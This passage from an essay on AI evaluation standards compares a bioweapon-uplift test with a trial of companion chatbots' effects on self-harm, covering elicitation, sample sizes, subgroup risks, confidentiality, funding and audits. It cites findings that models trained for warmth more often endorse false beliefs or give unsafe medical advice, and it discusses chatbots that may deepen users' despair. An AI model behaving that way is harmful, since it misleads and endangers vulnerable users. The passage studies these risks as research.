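| Harm pathway | Who would attack, where they fail now, and how the model would help | Who is at risk, and how long conversations might deepen despair or replace other help | Unchanged |
| Defined construct | Success at specified laboratory tasks | Self-harm and suicidal thoughts, on a measure clinicians already trust | Unchanged |
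| Comparison | The internet and older models | No chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or support from people | Unchanged |
| Elicitation | The best performance testers can get, with refusals removed | The released product's ordinary behaviour over weeks of conversation | Changed |
| Error rates | The chance of missing real help or reporting help that isn't there | The chance of missing real harm or reporting harm that isn't there | Unchanged |
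| Affected groups | Results for novices and experts, since anyone could be a victim | Results for teenagers and for people who have harmed themselves before | Changed |
| Outside access | A version without safeguards, in a secure setting | The finished product and real conversations, with users' consent | Changed |
| Declared interests | Funding, free access and the right to publish | The same | Unchanged |
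| Follow-up | Misuse, and new ways around the safeguards | Users' health over time, and after each change to the product | Changed |

The two evaluations differ most in elicitation. The virus team removes the safeguards, but the chatbot team should leave them on, because it wants to know what happens to people who use the product as sold. It also cannot rely on tests of the underlying model, because warmth is a large part of what companies sell in a companion chatbot, and training for warmth can change how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

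The chatbot team can measure the harm it cares about, which the virus team can never do. But it needs many more participants, because serious outcomes are rare. Suppose 2% of people would have a self-harm crisis within six months without the chatbot, and 3% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. A rise that small would still be important, because across ten million users it would mean 100,000 more people in crisis.

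An average could hide a large effect on some users. Suppose 5% of users are especially vulnerable, and the chatbot raises their risk by ten percentage points while lowering everyone else's by half a point. The average risk would rise by only 0.025 points, which is too little for almost any trial to detect. Researchers would have to choose the vulnerable groups in advance and recruit enough people from them. The trial guidelines' rule of thumb is that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself.

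Researchers also cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a product they expect to hurt them. They could instead recruit adults who already use it and randomly give half of them stronger protections, such as limits on long sessions or earlier referrals to a person. The trial would measure how much harm the protections prevent, which a regulator would need to know before requiring them. A developer could find thousands of participants among its own users in days, but an outside researcher would need the developer's help.

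The expected harm formula also works better for the chatbot, because the company knows how many people use it and a trial can estimate how often it harms them. A method that safety researchers developed for catastrophes may therefore give more reliable numbers for a harm that AI ethics researchers study.

### Obstacles

Some details are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. The Canadian institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted institutions and for the developer. Chatbot research has a similar problem with private conversations. In both cases a company could use confidentiality to hide a weak test, so the independent body should state what it saw, what it could not see, and whether it agrees with the conclusion.

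Published questions can also leak into the training data of later models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks only withholding a large share of the questions would reduce this risk substantially. But AI ethics researchers cannot judge whether a test measures the right thing without seeing its questions. Evaluators could publish a representative sample, explain how they wrote the rest, and let outside critics inspect the whole set under supervision.

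Good tests are expensive. A trial like Active Site's, but large enough to detect a doubling at the 0.005 level, might cost around $13 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that, beyond basic red-teaming, few evaluations involve representative numbers of people. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the first members and providing the initial money. A shared fund would make testers less dependent on any one client. But the forum belongs to the developers, so someone else would have to choose the testers and decide what they study.

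People at risk seldom help design the tests. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including one from the child-safety group Thorn, but none from a group representing patients or chatbot users. People who have been suicidal, and families who have lost someone, may recognise a dangerous pattern that engineers would miss. It is harder to say who should represent the possible victims of a biological attack, since anyone could be one. Options include public health officials and a randomly chosen panel of citizens. Such a panel would have little to add on laboratory technique but could question how much risk a company is willing to accept.

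Finally, outsiders can do little without the developer's cooperation. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a safe harbour, under which companies could face smaller penalties if they find a violation through auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it. That would give developers a reason to look for problems, but only if the law already penalised the violations. The paper's definition of safety also covers accidents caused by bias in a system, so its auditors could assess discrimination themselves.

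### Questions a standard cannot answer

Both teams could follow all nine items and still disagree about which problem should get more funding. The checklist can't rank a small chance of a catastrophe against a steady number of people in crisis. Companies already make such choices in their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that Nvidia's framework lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and hacking, while most others leave it out. Anyone who wants different priorities has to argue for them on moral and political grounds.

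A standard that requires developers to estimate a risk still leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr's nuclear limit and California's $1 billion figure were both choices, and people in other countries may choose differently. The people who would bear a model's risk are often not those who would profit from it. Better measurement can help them understand the risk, but it doesn't give them a say in how much to accept.

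Some people in each community also doubt that companies should build these systems at all. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if developers could not justify their tests, and many AI ethics researchers object to a few companies holding so much power, however well those companies test their models. Both groups could reasonably worry that a respected checklist would make a release look legitimate. Regulators could reduce that risk by using the checklist only to decide whether to believe a result, and leaving permission to build or release a model to a separate public decision.
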